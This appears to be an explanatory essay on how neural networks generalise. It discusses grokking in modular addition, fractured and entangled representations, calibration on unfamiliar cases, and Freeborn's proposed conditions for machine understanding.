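A causal model consists of reusable parts. When someone fixes one variable, only the part for that variable changes, and the rest of the model still applies. Reusable parts also help with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues' video networks made far fewer physical errors on new combinations of objects after training on a wider variety of combinations.

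Modular addition gives a clear example of a network that learned one procedure and reused it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of these right, but it did poorly on the other pairs until many training steps later, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%.

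Earlier research by Nanda and colleagues on a similar network suggests what had changed. Their network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle divided into 113 equal steps. Adding two numbers means turning through both angles. Because a full turn returns to the start, the final position gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. This procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network has never seen.

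Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training usually produces representations that are "fractured" and "entangled". A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that are used in different circumstances. For instance, a network might have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus problems and another for physics problems, so improving one would not help the other. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

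Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each one takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Researchers can also plot each internal neuron's activation at every point to see how the network builds the picture. One of the networks drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues conventionally trained another network to draw the same skull. The two outputs matched, but the Picbreeder network built the skull from orderly parts, while the other network's neurons showed a disorganised patchwork. Changing single weights in networks like the Picbreeder one also tended to vary the picture in more meaningful ways.

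They expect fractured representations to do the most harm where training data are sparse, because a network may have learned a general principle only for the cases where it had plenty of examples. This would make predictions at the edge of human knowledge less reliable. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the idea in causal terms. Two representations can match on all the observed data and still give different predictions about what an intervention would do.

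The skull experiment does not show worse prediction, however, because every possible input is a point in the picture and both networks give the right colour at every point. The difference appears only when someone changes the weights. The comparison also favours the Picbreeder network, because the skull was what that network happened to draw, while the other network had to fit a picture that came from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and their paper a position paper, and they don't claim that all networks trained by gradient descent must have the problem.

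Modular addition shows that ordinary training does not always leave concepts fragmented. But Freeborn points out that conditions were favourable, because the task has a simple underlying rule and training penalised large weights, which pushed the network towards simpler solutions. According to earlier work he cites, the network keeps memorising without that penalty. Language models seem to do arithmetic less systematically. He describes a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that they combine many rules of thumb, each covering some cases, rather than memorising sums or following the general rule.

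A network doesn't strictly need reusable parts to predict a novel case correctly. A patchwork of separate rules can do it if the rule used for that case is accurate. But reusable parts affect how far researchers can generalise from a test. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a hypothesis unified if evidence for one part also supports the others. If a network adds by rotation, success on 1,000 unseen pairs is good evidence about the remaining pairs. If it uses hundreds of separate rules of thumb, Goodman's problem returns, because the same success is weak evidence about pairs that depend on a rule the test didn't reach.

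### Registering that a case is unfamiliar

A network that relies on a stable cue doesn't need to represent that a case is new. The spots on a leaf mean the same at farm C as at farms A and B, so 75% is still right. But usually nobody knows in advance whether a cue will remain stable.

Suppose a chemical test correctly predicts whether a compound works 75% of the time in familiar families of compounds. When chemists tried it on ten new families, it did equally well in six of them and no better than a coin toss in the other four. For the first compound from an eleventh family, the test's result should therefore get a confidence of

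0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%.

A network can give this answer only if its activations distinguish a new family from a familiar one. Otherwise it will output 75% and be overconfident by 10 points on average across new families. Once the chemists have measured some compounds from the eleventh family, the right confidence moves towards 75% or 50%.

The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem don't face this difficulty because they are told what has changed, whereas a deployed network has to infer it. Some networks' predictions drift towards the average rate in the training data on strange inputs, which can have a similar effect, but that rate may be wrong for the new cases.

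Unfamiliarity is also different from a probability near 50%. The right forecast might be 50% for both a fair coin and an untested drug. After three successes in a row, the forecast for the coin should stay at 50%, while the forecast for the drug should rise. A network that represents only the 50% can make both initial forecasts correctly, but has no basis for raising one and not the other.

### Curve fitting or understanding?

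According to Freeborn, much of the dispute over whether deep learning systems understand anything comes from the lack of an agreed definition of understanding. Sceptics call the systems elaborate curve fitters. This is literally true of networks of rectified linear units, because their output is a surface made of flat pieces that training adjusts to fit the data.

The sceptics' best argument is that many different functions fit the same data, and training favours any that fit well, whether or not they follow the real regularity. Networks therefore often learn shortcuts that fail after a modest change in the inputs. In an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a network was trained to return the number it was given, using only even numbers. It also worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, which a person who understood the task would have returned correctly.

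The best counterargument is that "curve fitter" describes the kind of function a network computes, not whether that function tracks something real. A surface made of flat pieces can fit a law of nature as closely as it can fit a coincidence in the data. Some networks also succeed in cases that superficial patterns would not cover. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent board positions that no legal game can reach, and the moves it predicted were still mostly legal for those positions. Memorised sequences of moves seem unlikely to explain this.

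Whether networks extrapolate or only interpolate, a frequent point of dispute, depends on how interpolation is defined. Balestriero and colleagues count a prediction as interpolation only if the input is a weighted average of training inputs. With more than about 100 dimensions, almost no new input meets this condition, so nearly every prediction by a modern network is extrapolation by this definition. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, replies that natural data occupy a much smaller curved surface within that space, and that most successful predictions interpolate along it. Both can be right about the same network, so a test should specify the kind of novelty instead of relying on these terms.

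Freeborn proposes that a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing.
2. The model tracks the property without merely memorising examples.
3. Stable rules connect the model to the world, such as which token stands for which square of an Othello board.
4. The system itself can use the model to derive approximately correct predictions.

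Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and does not require consciousness or knowledge of causes. It also does not require calibrated probabilities, so a system could meet all four conditions without predictive grip.

Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often understand things, but in fragments. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A patchwork is usually easier to learn than a general rule, and once it fits the training data well, further training does little to reorganise it. This would explain why the same system can do something difficult and then fail at something that looks easier. Freeborn adds that much human understanding is piecemeal too. For example, a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss one thrown on the Moon.

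In one of Freeborn's less convincing examples, a network with 4,481 weights learned the shape of a ring from 262,144 points, each labelled with a number that is zero on the ring's surface. The learned surface had exactly one hole, though none of the labels were about holes. Freeborn counts this as understanding that the ring has one hole. But any sufficiently accurate copy of a ring has one hole, and a separate program had to extract the surface and count its holes. He treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network does not meet his fourth condition.

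In another example, Freeborn built Kepler's laws into a system and fitted it to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. It found an orbital eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. A version without those laws fitted the planet's positions in the sky but had no representation of an orbit. Freeborn acknowledges that it is debatable how much of the result came from the learning and how much from the design. The same question applies to the orbit network of Liu and colleagues, which they gave smooth coordinates and a short context.

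Freeborn leaves language models for later work because they raise two separate questions: whether a model understands language, and whether this gives it an understanding of the world that language describes. A model asked about a new drug might represent how such drugs act in the body, or only how people write about them. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on drugs whose trial results go against the tone of everything written about them beforehand.
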